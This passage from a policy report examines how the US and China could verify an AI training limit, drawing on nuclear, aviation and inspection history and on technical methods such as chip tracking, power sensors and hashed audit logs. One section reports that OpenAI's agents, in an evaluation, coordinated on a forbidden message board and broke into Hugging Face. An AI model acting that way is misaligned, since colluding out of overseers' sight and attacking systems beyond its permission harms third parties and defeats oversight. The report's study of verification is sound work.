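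The Americans did not need to believe him. One of the scientists due to go told a reporter that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives, but that the experiments would be valuable anyway (Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts : 2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*). He could take that view because he and his colleagues would be using their own instruments.

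When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, however, it required the Americans to switch off their equipment during nuclear tests. The stations therefore showed what seismometers could detect from inside the country but did not measure the explosions the two governments were arguing about.

The governments later did this themselves in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control, and considers research on verifying AI agreements suitable for cooperation between rivals too. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the test ban talks from 1982 to 1990, found that the talks changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and that opponents of a test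 ban had exaggerated the technical uncertainties for political reasons.

It is hard to say how much of this the NRDC caused. Амрамина and Пилипенко conclude that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot, but Gorbachev was opening up other parts of Soviet military policy in the same years. The example also gives limited support to domestic oversight, because the credibility came from the American equipment and the domestic Soviet body was an arm of the state. Independence mattered more on the American side, where the NRDC could accept an offer that its own government did not want. An independent AI regulator might be useful in a similar way, by letting foreign experts in when its government is reluctant to.

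### American aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Governments have relied on one another's aviation regulators for decades. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries usually accept the certificate after a limited review of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs. China kept buying Boeing aircraft on these terms during many disputes with Washington. By early 2019, Chinese airlines had almost a hundred of the new 737 MAX jets, more than any other country's airlines.

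The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Those employees did not always tell the FAA what it needed to know about a new system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Pilots' manuals did not mention the system, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about it.

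In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. That December its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. Foreign regulators did not see this estimate until Congress published it a year later.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, citing similarities between the two crashes. The same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it was airworthy. Britain, the European Union and Canada all grounded it before the FAA did on the afternoon of 13 March.

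China's trade dispute with the United States may have influenced its decision, as some people believed, but close American allies reached the same conclusion within two days. Grounding some aircraft also did far less harm than another crash would have, so a regulator could do it without being sure that the FAA was wrong. A rival state could lose trust in a domestic AI regulator just as fast, especially if suspending the agreement would do the rival little harm.

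American institutions then exposed a great deal about Boeing and the FAA. A House committee investigated for 18 months, published Boeing's internal messages and severely criticized the FAA. The Justice Department criminally charged Boeing. The FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join a review of how it had certified the aircraft, and the reviewers reported publicly that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS.

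This openness probably helped the 737 MAX return to service, but it did not restore foreign regulators' old reliance on the FAA. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. European regulators insisted on approving the design changes themselves and cleared it two months later. China cleared it in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

China's long reliance on the FAA is evidence that a rival will accept an American regulator's word on something important. But the FAA had no reason to endanger Chinese passengers, and Americans were flying on the same aircraft. The FAA was also checking a company, whereas under a limit on AI training, the United States itself might gain from a violation that its regulator was supposed to report. And the 737 MAX's faults became obvious because aircraft crashed, while a successful secret training run would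 cause no accident that revealed it.

### What recent scrutiny of OpenAI tells a rival

American institutions have begun to examine AI developers in public too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They had coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

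METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, so readers could tell roughly how much to allow for the redactions. One critic objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

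In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation. The suit still shows foreign governments that a state can act against a leading developer without asking the president. It may also force OpenAI to hand over documents that METR did not see.

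A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American company would have trouble keeping a serious failure quiet, because the incident became public within weeks and outsiders with different interests are now examining it. But this conclusion is only about companies. OpenAI agreed to let METR in, and the people running a classified project would probably refuse. If a state sued over such a project, the federal government could ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret. Ziosi and other researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November, thought that California still had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents even from companies.

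### What an embarrassing finding adds

Findings against the government itself would be much more useful to a rival. Suppose Chinese officials are again 70 per cent confident that the United States is complying, and think there is a 60 per cent chance that the government has captured its regulator. A captured regulator clears every violation, while an honest one clears one in ten. The chance that a violation is cleared is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, and a clean report raises the officials' confidence from 70 to 78 per cent.

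Now suppose that before this report the regulator publishes something that embarrasses the government. It might reveal that the national project kept poor records or shut inspectors out of a building for a week. An honest regulator publishes a finding like this in half of all years, and a captured one in only one year out of ten. After one such finding, the chance that the regulator is captured falls from 0.60 to:

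(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.23

The false-clearance rate falls to 0.31, and the next clean report raises confidence to 0.88. If the regulator publishes another embarrassing finding the following year, the chance of capture falls to 0.06 and a clean report raises confidence to 0.94, enough for a state that needs 0.90. This assumes that a complying government is as likely to have captured its regulator as a cheating one, so each embarrassing finding changes only Chinese officials' view of the regulator.

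If a year passes without an embarrassing finding from the regulator, the chance that it has been captured rises to 0.73, and a clean report is worth only 0.76. A spotless record that a government is proud of may therefore make its regulator less believable.

How much a finding reassures China depends on what it reports. A captured regulator would publish a finding against a private company almost as readily as an honest regulator would, so China should learn little from it about oversight of a national project. If the regulator reported a breach of the training limit, Chinese officials would trust the regulator more but the American government less. The most reassuring findings embarrass the government without revealing a violation.

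A government that understood this could let a captured regulator publish a few harmless criticisms to look independent. The next table shows how confident Chinese officials should be after a clean report, depending on how often they think a captured regulator would publish such criticisms. The honest regulator still publishes one in half of all years.

| Embarrassing findings so far | Captured regulator publishes in 1 year out of 10 | In 3 years out of 10 | In 5 years out of 10 |
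|---|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| One, in one year | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Two, in two years | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Embarrassing findings are not evidence of a regulator's independence if a captured regulator would publish them as often as an honest one. Chinese officials should therefore consider how much each finding harmed the government. The government could easily stage criticism of the project's paperwork, but it would find it much harder to stage a finding that stops an important training run for two months, because it would lose those two months. If a captured regulator would publish something that damaging in only one year out of twenty, a single such finding would be enough to make the next clean report worth 0.91.

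Chinese officials could learn even more from a problem that their own intelligence had already found. Suppose they know that the project misreported the size of a training run, and the American government does not know that they know. If the regulator publishes the mistake, the disclosure was probably not staged. If the regulator had access to the records and still reports no problems, they have good reason to distrust it. This test takes little effort, but they may have to wait years for a suitable problem.

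The numbers in the table are invented, and there is no record from which to estimate the real ones. No AI regulator has yet published a finding against its own government's frontier project. A new regulator would start in the first row, and an agreement might end before the regulator reached the third.

### Whether openness can support an agreement between unequal states

Suppose a clean American report raises Chinese officials' confidence in American compliance from 0.70 to 0.94. American officials still have to judge China, which has no free press or opposition party. If they also start at 0.70 but think there is a 95 per cent chance that the Chinese government controls its regulator, a clean Chinese report raises their confidence only to 0.71. An agreement needs both sides to be confident enough, so a better American regulator is not sufficient.

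Aviation regulators already trust some countries' certificates more than others. When China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, European regulators continued their own review instead of simply accepting the Chinese certificate, although they had accepted American certificates for decades with far less checking.

One-sided reassurance might even make an agreement less stable. If China wanted to race ahead only because it feared American cheating, it would lose that motive once it knew that the United States was complying. But if China hoped to gain a lead, it would learn that this was a good time to cheat. American officials, unable to tell which motive China had, might leave the agreement even if China was keeping it.

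Broz's work suggests that a closed country can partly make up for its opaque politics by choosing a promise that outsiders can check more easily. A fixed exchange rate is one example, because anyone can see when a government abandons it. In Broz's data on more than 100 countries between 1973 and 1995, a complete autocracy had about a 58 per cent chance of fixing its exchange rate, compared with 44 per cent for a full democracy. For AI, this would mean China accepting more checking by foreigners or by technical means than the United States does.

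For American confidence to reach 0.90, those other checks could miss at most about 27 per cent of violations, assuming they fail independently of the Chinese regulator. Chinese officials who already had 0.94 confidence because of the American regulator would need no further checks. But Beijing would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that put foreign inspectors or devices in Chinese data centres and none in American ones. The 1986 agreement between the NRDC and the Academy provided for stations in both countries, and the intermediate-range missile treaty put inspectors in both.

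If both countries have to accept the same outside checks, those checks must be strict enough for the less open one. A credible American regulator would then give China extra assurance, but it would not spare American data centres any inspections. American officials might fairly ask what they gained from a regulator that embarrassed them in public. Part of the answer is that Americans have their own reasons to want someone watching a national project. The regulator could also keep China in the agreement if the outside checks broke down for a while.

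The difference between the two countries may also be smaller than their political systems suggest, because it depends on how open each government is about the activity in question, and both would probably classify a national AI project. The United States would still have an independent press, an opposition party and courts, all of which make a leak more likely. But if its inspectors worked in secret and the president could dismiss them, Chinese officials might view the American project much as American officials view the Chinese one.

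## What outside and technical checks can establish without a domestic regulator

If neither government believes the other's regulator about a classified project, each will want evidence the other's officials cannot alter. Chinese inspectors could count the chips in American data centres, sensors could record what those chips do, and satellites could look for undeclared data centres. Some of these checks could start almost at once, while others exist only as designs, and they differ in whom a rival would still have to trust.

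### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other if both governments were closely involved in AI development. They recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. For chips already in use, inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them.

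Inspections need no new technology. *Summary* (March 2026), which Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimates that they could begin almost immediately if governments allowed them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. Video could save some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the camera. But the auditor then depends on the host's staff, which matters more when the host is a rival government than when it is a company buying chips.

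Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be fairly close. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips would need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on this.

### Measuring what the chips do

A count of chips shows how much training a country could do, but not how much it has done. Measuring electricity can reveal more, because chips draw current in different patterns when training a model than when answering users' questions. A sensor clamped to the power supply can record these patterns without reading any data.

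In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current a chip draws can reveal forbidden training. In November, Kimpson recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip doing permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It also caught all 188 bursts of training mixed into permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

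These are very good results, but the model was tiny by frontier standards and the test involved one chip. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. If that recording is wrong, the monitor may miss training without any sign of a problem.

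Inspectors can also compare a data centre's computing capacity with the amount its permitted work used, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 60 million. If the operator can show that permitted work used all but 7 million, the run cannot have happened there that month. But 7 million unexplained chip-hours a month would be enough for a forbidden run after nine months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total across data centres.

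### Re-running a sample of the work

To do this sum, inspectors need to know that the operator's account of the permitted work is true. Several researchers propose recording everything and then checking a small part of it:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables calculate a short code, or hash, from each piece of data that passes. Any change to the data would change the hash.
2. The rival receives the hashes, which do not reveal the data. The operator keeps the data.
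3. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there repeat the calculations and report only whether the results match the operator's account and the rules of the agreement.

The sample can be small because the operator does not know which records the rival will pick. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. A large training run would probably affect far more records than that. If it affected one in twenty, 100 checks would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding it.

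Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the recording device in June 2026 and estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would sit between the data centre and the outside world, so it would be hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but the device would not directly detect the run. The rival would also need guards or cameras to be sure the building had no other connections.

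A Chinese official would not trust an American processor to calculate the hashes, and an American official would not trust a Chinese one to send out only those hashes. The design therefore splits the light in an optical cable, so each side gets its own copy of the signal to check on its own machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on a similar system, assumes that each government will distrust every chip it has not made and assembled at home.

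The draft also raises the problem of what to do when a record fails to match. The cause could be cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If the rival treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, the checks would deter nobody. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate, so the system would still rely on people's judgement, which it was meant to avoid.

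### Testing a model without seeing it

The training limit would also require safety tests, and a rival would want to know whether the developer had run them on the right model and reported the results honestly. The developer will not hand over its model, and the rival may not want to share its test questions, because the developer could then prepare the model to pass.

Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, helps with both problems. The chip processes data in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read, and issues a certificate showing which program it ran. Both sides approve the program beforehand. The developer then loads its model, the tester loads the questions, and the chip releases only the result they agreed to share.

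In 2024 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute tried a double-blind evaluation with a small, public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote PySyft. A pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August was the first to use real secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American auditing non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers never saw the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or answers.

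However, the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the chip's protections to hold against the company that owned the machines. This is reasonable for a commercial test, where nobody expects Google to attack its own hardware. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The UK government's call for information from industry, *Secure AI infrastructure*, also lists confidential computing among the technologies that still need to improve.

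For state secrets, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the two governments would build, maintain and guard together. The developer would bring its model and records there, and hashes from its own data centre would prove they were genuine. Samples of the training could also be re-run there. Both governments would have to agree on the centre's location, inspect its machines closely and watch them continuously.

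Even a perfectly secure test shows only what it measures, and MIRI thinks AI capabilities are still outpacing testers' ability to measure them. Dong favours technical checks over promises but calls it naive to think such checks can take the politics out of AI, because somebody still has to choose the test data and set the red lines.

### What a rival could verify, claim by claim

| Claim | Main methods | Readiness in late 2026 | Whom the rival must still trust |
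|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Inspectors and cameras; chips that report their location | Inspectors could start now; location reports need better protection | Its inspectors, and the host to keep letting them in |
| Size of a training run | Power sensors, compute accounting, re-running a sample | Laboratory tests and early pilots | The people who install and guard the equipment, and those who run the secure facility |
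| Which tests a model passed | Confidential computing, with proof that the tested model is the one in use | Works for a commercial model; not safe enough for state secrets | The chip's maker, the owner of the machines and the designers of the tests |
| Internal use of a model | Recording traffic in the data centre and comparing samples with a list of approved models and uses | Mostly designs | The same people as for training runs, and whoever classifies each use |
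| Absence of undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence, chip sales records, whistleblowers | Fairly good for very large sites, poor for small ones | Its own intelligence agencies, chip makers and insiders |

Internal use means what a developer does with a model it has not released, such as having it carry out AI research. A national project might never release its models. Scher and Thiergart think a rival could monitor every copy of a model only if very strong security kept the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device mainly for traffic between a model and outside customers, so it would need further work before it could check a laboratory with no outside customers.

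In the first four rows, the rival already knows which building to look at. The last row is the hardest, and better sensors in declared data centres do little to help.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The best public figures on hidden chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but could identify the buildings for only 15 per cent. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

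Satellites can find large data centres fairly reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used model, although this rests on a single study. They think nobody could completely rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it.

A site at the bottom of that range could still exceed some proposed limits on training. At about 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in roughly a month. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed AI agreements with strict training limits. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, and the others at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴. Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on the limit, and they would become less useful each time governments lowered it.

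Tracking new chips could make the problem smaller over time. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If inspectors followed every chip from these factories to a declared data centre, a rival would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. American officials would be fairly comfortable with a system based on Taiwanese and South Korean companies, but Chinese officials might not be. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so inspectors would need to visit those factories too.

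A government that wanted to cheat would use a hidden site if checks were weakest there. Suppose sensors would catch 99 per cent of American violations in declared data centres, but satellites and intelligence would catch only 60 per cent of those at hidden sites. Clean results from all the checks would then raise China's confidence in American compliance from 0.70 to 0.85, and perfect sensors would not raise it further.

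### Six layers, and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the rival's own intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that any of the six, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. They consider only large projects that use thousands of chips for months, since these leave more evidence and involve more people.

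Features inside the chips could eventually provide the most precise evidence, but a rival may not trust the manufacturer. Technicians could add network taps and sensors to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a government could probably get round all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government.

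Those two layers also depend on the country being checked, because only its own law could protect an engineer who told foreign interviewers about a classified project. Foreign intelligence is the only one of the six layers a rival might be able to use without the other government's cooperation. So even a system with no domestic regulator would rely partly on domestic institutions, and a rival would have to judge whether those institutions would still work when the government had something to hide.

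Harack and colleagues thought rules on data centre computing would probably become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They judged that in 2025 states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. For a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, their answer was "no" in 2025 and "maybe" after five years of effort. They rated verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same effort.

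Most of that effort has yet to happen. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, and reported that most of the promising technologies had not become working prototypes. It recommended building the first fully verifiable data centre and holding contests that reward teams for cheating on mock agreements without being caught. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

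Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two verification projects already under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot that re-runs calculations from a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification equipment on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's equipment and publishes both the failures and the successes. A rival state could learn more from those failures than from a company's demonstration, though it might still wonder whether the government funding the team had withheld some results.

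Researchers from the two countries are also working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two governments could verify. This work might make it easier for each government to accept equipment the other helped design.

### How much an audit can rule out

Auditors of AI companies also have to decide how much to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors mainly examine a particular AI system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They take less on trust at higher levels, and at level 4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything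 important.

Level 4 would be extremely intrusive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it would include inspections at short notice, proof that the hardware is what the company claims, continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, and laboratory tests that destroy some of the hardware. The tests are destructive because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without ruining it.

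In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Pilots since then have tested parts of such an audit, such as power monitoring and secret tests of a secret model. None has combined them into an audit that could rule out deception by a company, let alone by a government.

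A rival state would probably want something close to level 4, since its main fear is that the other government is lying. A level 2 auditor working for a foreign or international body would be harder for the American government to pressure than an American regulator, but would still be reading records that Americans had chosen and prepared.

### Why states refuse the inspectors who would convince their rivals

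In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states keep paying for arms races, even when both sides could save money by agreeing to stop, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who can confirm that a country has no forbidden missiles may also learn where it keeps its other weapons and how to destroy them.

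Each state will therefore reveal only so much, and its rival needs to see a certain minimum. If that minimum is more than the state will reveal, the two reach no agreement, even if both would keep one. Coe and Vaynman found evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Three cases are too few to show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but Coe and Vaynman estimate that these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

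AI could make the trade-off worse. A complete list of a country's data centres would help a rival check a declaration, but would also help it plan sabotage or an air strike. A national project that gathered its chips into a few sites would be especially easy to attack. Inspectors inside the buildings might also get close enough to help someone steal the model.

Hashes and confidential computing could ease the problem because they would let a rival check a claim without seeing the data behind it. This is their main advantage over human inspectors, who would remember what they saw. But governments trust these tools least where the secrets are most valuable, so the tools would be easier to introduce in commercial data centres than in classified projects. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments prepare by keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military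 hardware, so that inspectors could visit the facilities without seeing that equipment.

A government may also see the checking equipment as a threat. In May 2025 American legislators proposed that exported advanced chips be able to report their location. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it sold in China, and mentioned the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export controls would be a good place to test tools for a later international agreement. The tools might well work for that purpose, but Chinese officials would remember that Americans had first built them to enforce restrictions on China.

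### Inspectors in Iraq and Iran

An international inspectorate might seem to avoid these suspicions, since it would belong to neither side. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It did much of this very well, and it uncovered evidence that no Iraqi regulator would have published. In 1995 its inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq, confronted with this evidence, admitted running a biological weapons programme.

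But UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from national governments and relied on the United States for surveillance flights and much of its intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections as cover to spy on Iraq. The Washington Post reported that the agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

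By then the inspections had ended. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The bombing targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had long complained that some inspectors were spies, and the newspaper reports showed that the complaint had some basis. Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. Meanwhile, the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

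Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it hid documents and lied about its past programmes for years afterwards. Coe and Vaynman argue that it avoided full openness because this would have exposed the regime to attack. If they are right, a rival should be careful about treating every refusal as a sign of cheating. The United States treated Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

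The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, is a permanent organisation with its own staff and decades of experience. On 12 June 2025 its board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, of bias and of helping to prepare the way for the attack, although he had said during the fighting that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July, and the inspectors left within days.

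In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and inspectors visited some sites that the attacks had not damaged. Later that month UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about the bombed sites and Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The agency had estimated before the attacks that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Five months after the attacks, it still could not confirm where the uranium was.

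Iran had its own reasons for keeping inspectors away, and its accusations against Grossi do not show that the IAEA's findings were wrong. But a host government would see from this history that even honest inspectors can leave behind information useful to an enemy, and its rival would see that a host can end inspections within weeks, just when the rival most wants to know what is happening. An AI inspectorate could try to avoid Iraq's experience by employing its own staff and refusing to use equipment from national intelligence agencies. Iran's experience would be harder to avoid, because no inspectorate can promise that a member state will not attack the inspected sites.

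## Arrangements in which an outside body checks the domestic regulator

A rival state can use a domestic regulator's findings without simply trusting them if the regulator inspects everything and a smaller outside team rechecks some of its work. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the early 1970s, and several AI proposals would do something similar.

### How nuclear inspectors use a country's own accounts

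Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Paragraph 7 requires each state to maintain a system of accounting for its nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings and must take its own measurements.

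Suppose a plant's books show 500 kilograms of plutonium and a stock count finds 497. The IAEA reports three kilograms as unaccounted for and states how accurate it thinks the measurements are. Its inspectors can take duplicate samples, check that the plant's instruments work and use their own equipment. They randomly choose some of what they examine and may make some routine visits without warning.

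Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounts and avoid unnecessary duplication. Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how much to inspect, including how far the plant's operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system, how promptly the state reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. A state with good accounts can therefore expect fewer inspections, but it will always face some.

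The rules also cap routine inspections. For a large plutonium plant, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of the kilograms of plutonium it holds or processes. A plant with 400 kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms up to 1,200. If the IAEA thinks a state has not given it enough information, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspectors cannot enter.

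### When the government runs the plant

Functional independence is a narrow test. A government could do well on it by having one ministry run its nuclear plants and another account for the nuclear material, even if both answer to the same president. This separation helps catch a plant manager who hides a loss of material, but it helps much less if the president has ordered both ministries to divert plutonium to a bomb.

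The IAEA's own measurements are the main protection against false declarations, and they can work even in a country with no independent regulator. In 1992 North Korea, whose government ran its nuclear plants and kept the accounts, told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples and found signs that it had separated plutonium in at least three different years.

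If an AI agreement followed INFCIRC/153, a country whose regulator belonged to the national project would get little or no reduction in outside checks. The two governments would also have to set the caps on inspection with national projects in mind, because the nuclear caps depend on the type of plant and the quantity of material, and are the same whether a company or an army runs the plant.

Military work is a bigger problem because INFCIRC/153 covers only peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine. The state has to tell the IAEA and promise not to make a bomb with the material, but the IAEA does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would let a national project escape inspection by calling a training run military.

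The treaty also does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept these inspections, because it recognises them as nuclear powers. A training limit that covered the American and Chinese militaries would therefore require more of both governments than the nuclear system ever has.

### The Soviet objection to Euratom

During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union had to decide how far to trust Western inspectors. Six western European countries, including West Germany, had founded Euratom in 1957. Euratom had its own inspectors, partly because its members feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. In 1966 the United States proposed that the treaty accept either IAEA inspection or an "equivalent", by which it meant Euratom's.

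The Soviet delegation called this self-monitoring, according to one of its members, Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviets would not accept a system in which American allies inspected each other.

Euratom was more independent of West Germany than any purely German regulator could have been, because its French and Dutch members did not want a German bomb. Moscow still refused to rely on it alone, and so did some friendlier governments. Japan objected to self-monitoring. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, said he had no doubts about Euratom himself but did not know how to convince 120 other countries. Some of them, he said, might want to form groups and inspect themselves, like the "Sovatom" and "Arabatom" that one American official imagined.

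In the summer of 1967, four American and Soviet diplomats discussed the deadlock, and Timerbaev suggested wording that would let countries reach agreements with the IAEA either individually or together with others. This suited Moscow because it did not mention Euratom, but it still allowed Euratom's members to negotiate as a group. The Soviet delegation proposed a draft along these lines on 1 September. Foster understood the draft to mean that the IAEA would verify Euratom's system, according to a history that the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified.

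West Germany and Italy complained that the draft discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain had tried to soften this complaint by offering to accept inspection of their own peaceful nuclear work. The final treaty kept the phrase. In 1973, the IAEA, Euratom and seven countries signed a detailed agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973).

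Under this agreement, IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections. They only watch if that is enough for their purposes, but they can take their own measurements in cases the two bodies have agreed on or if something urgent and unforeseen comes up. Their samples normally come from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom's. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from the inspections IAEA inspectors attended and its reports on the others. The IAEA accepts a cap on its inspections of each plant only as long as Euratom keeps up its own inspections.

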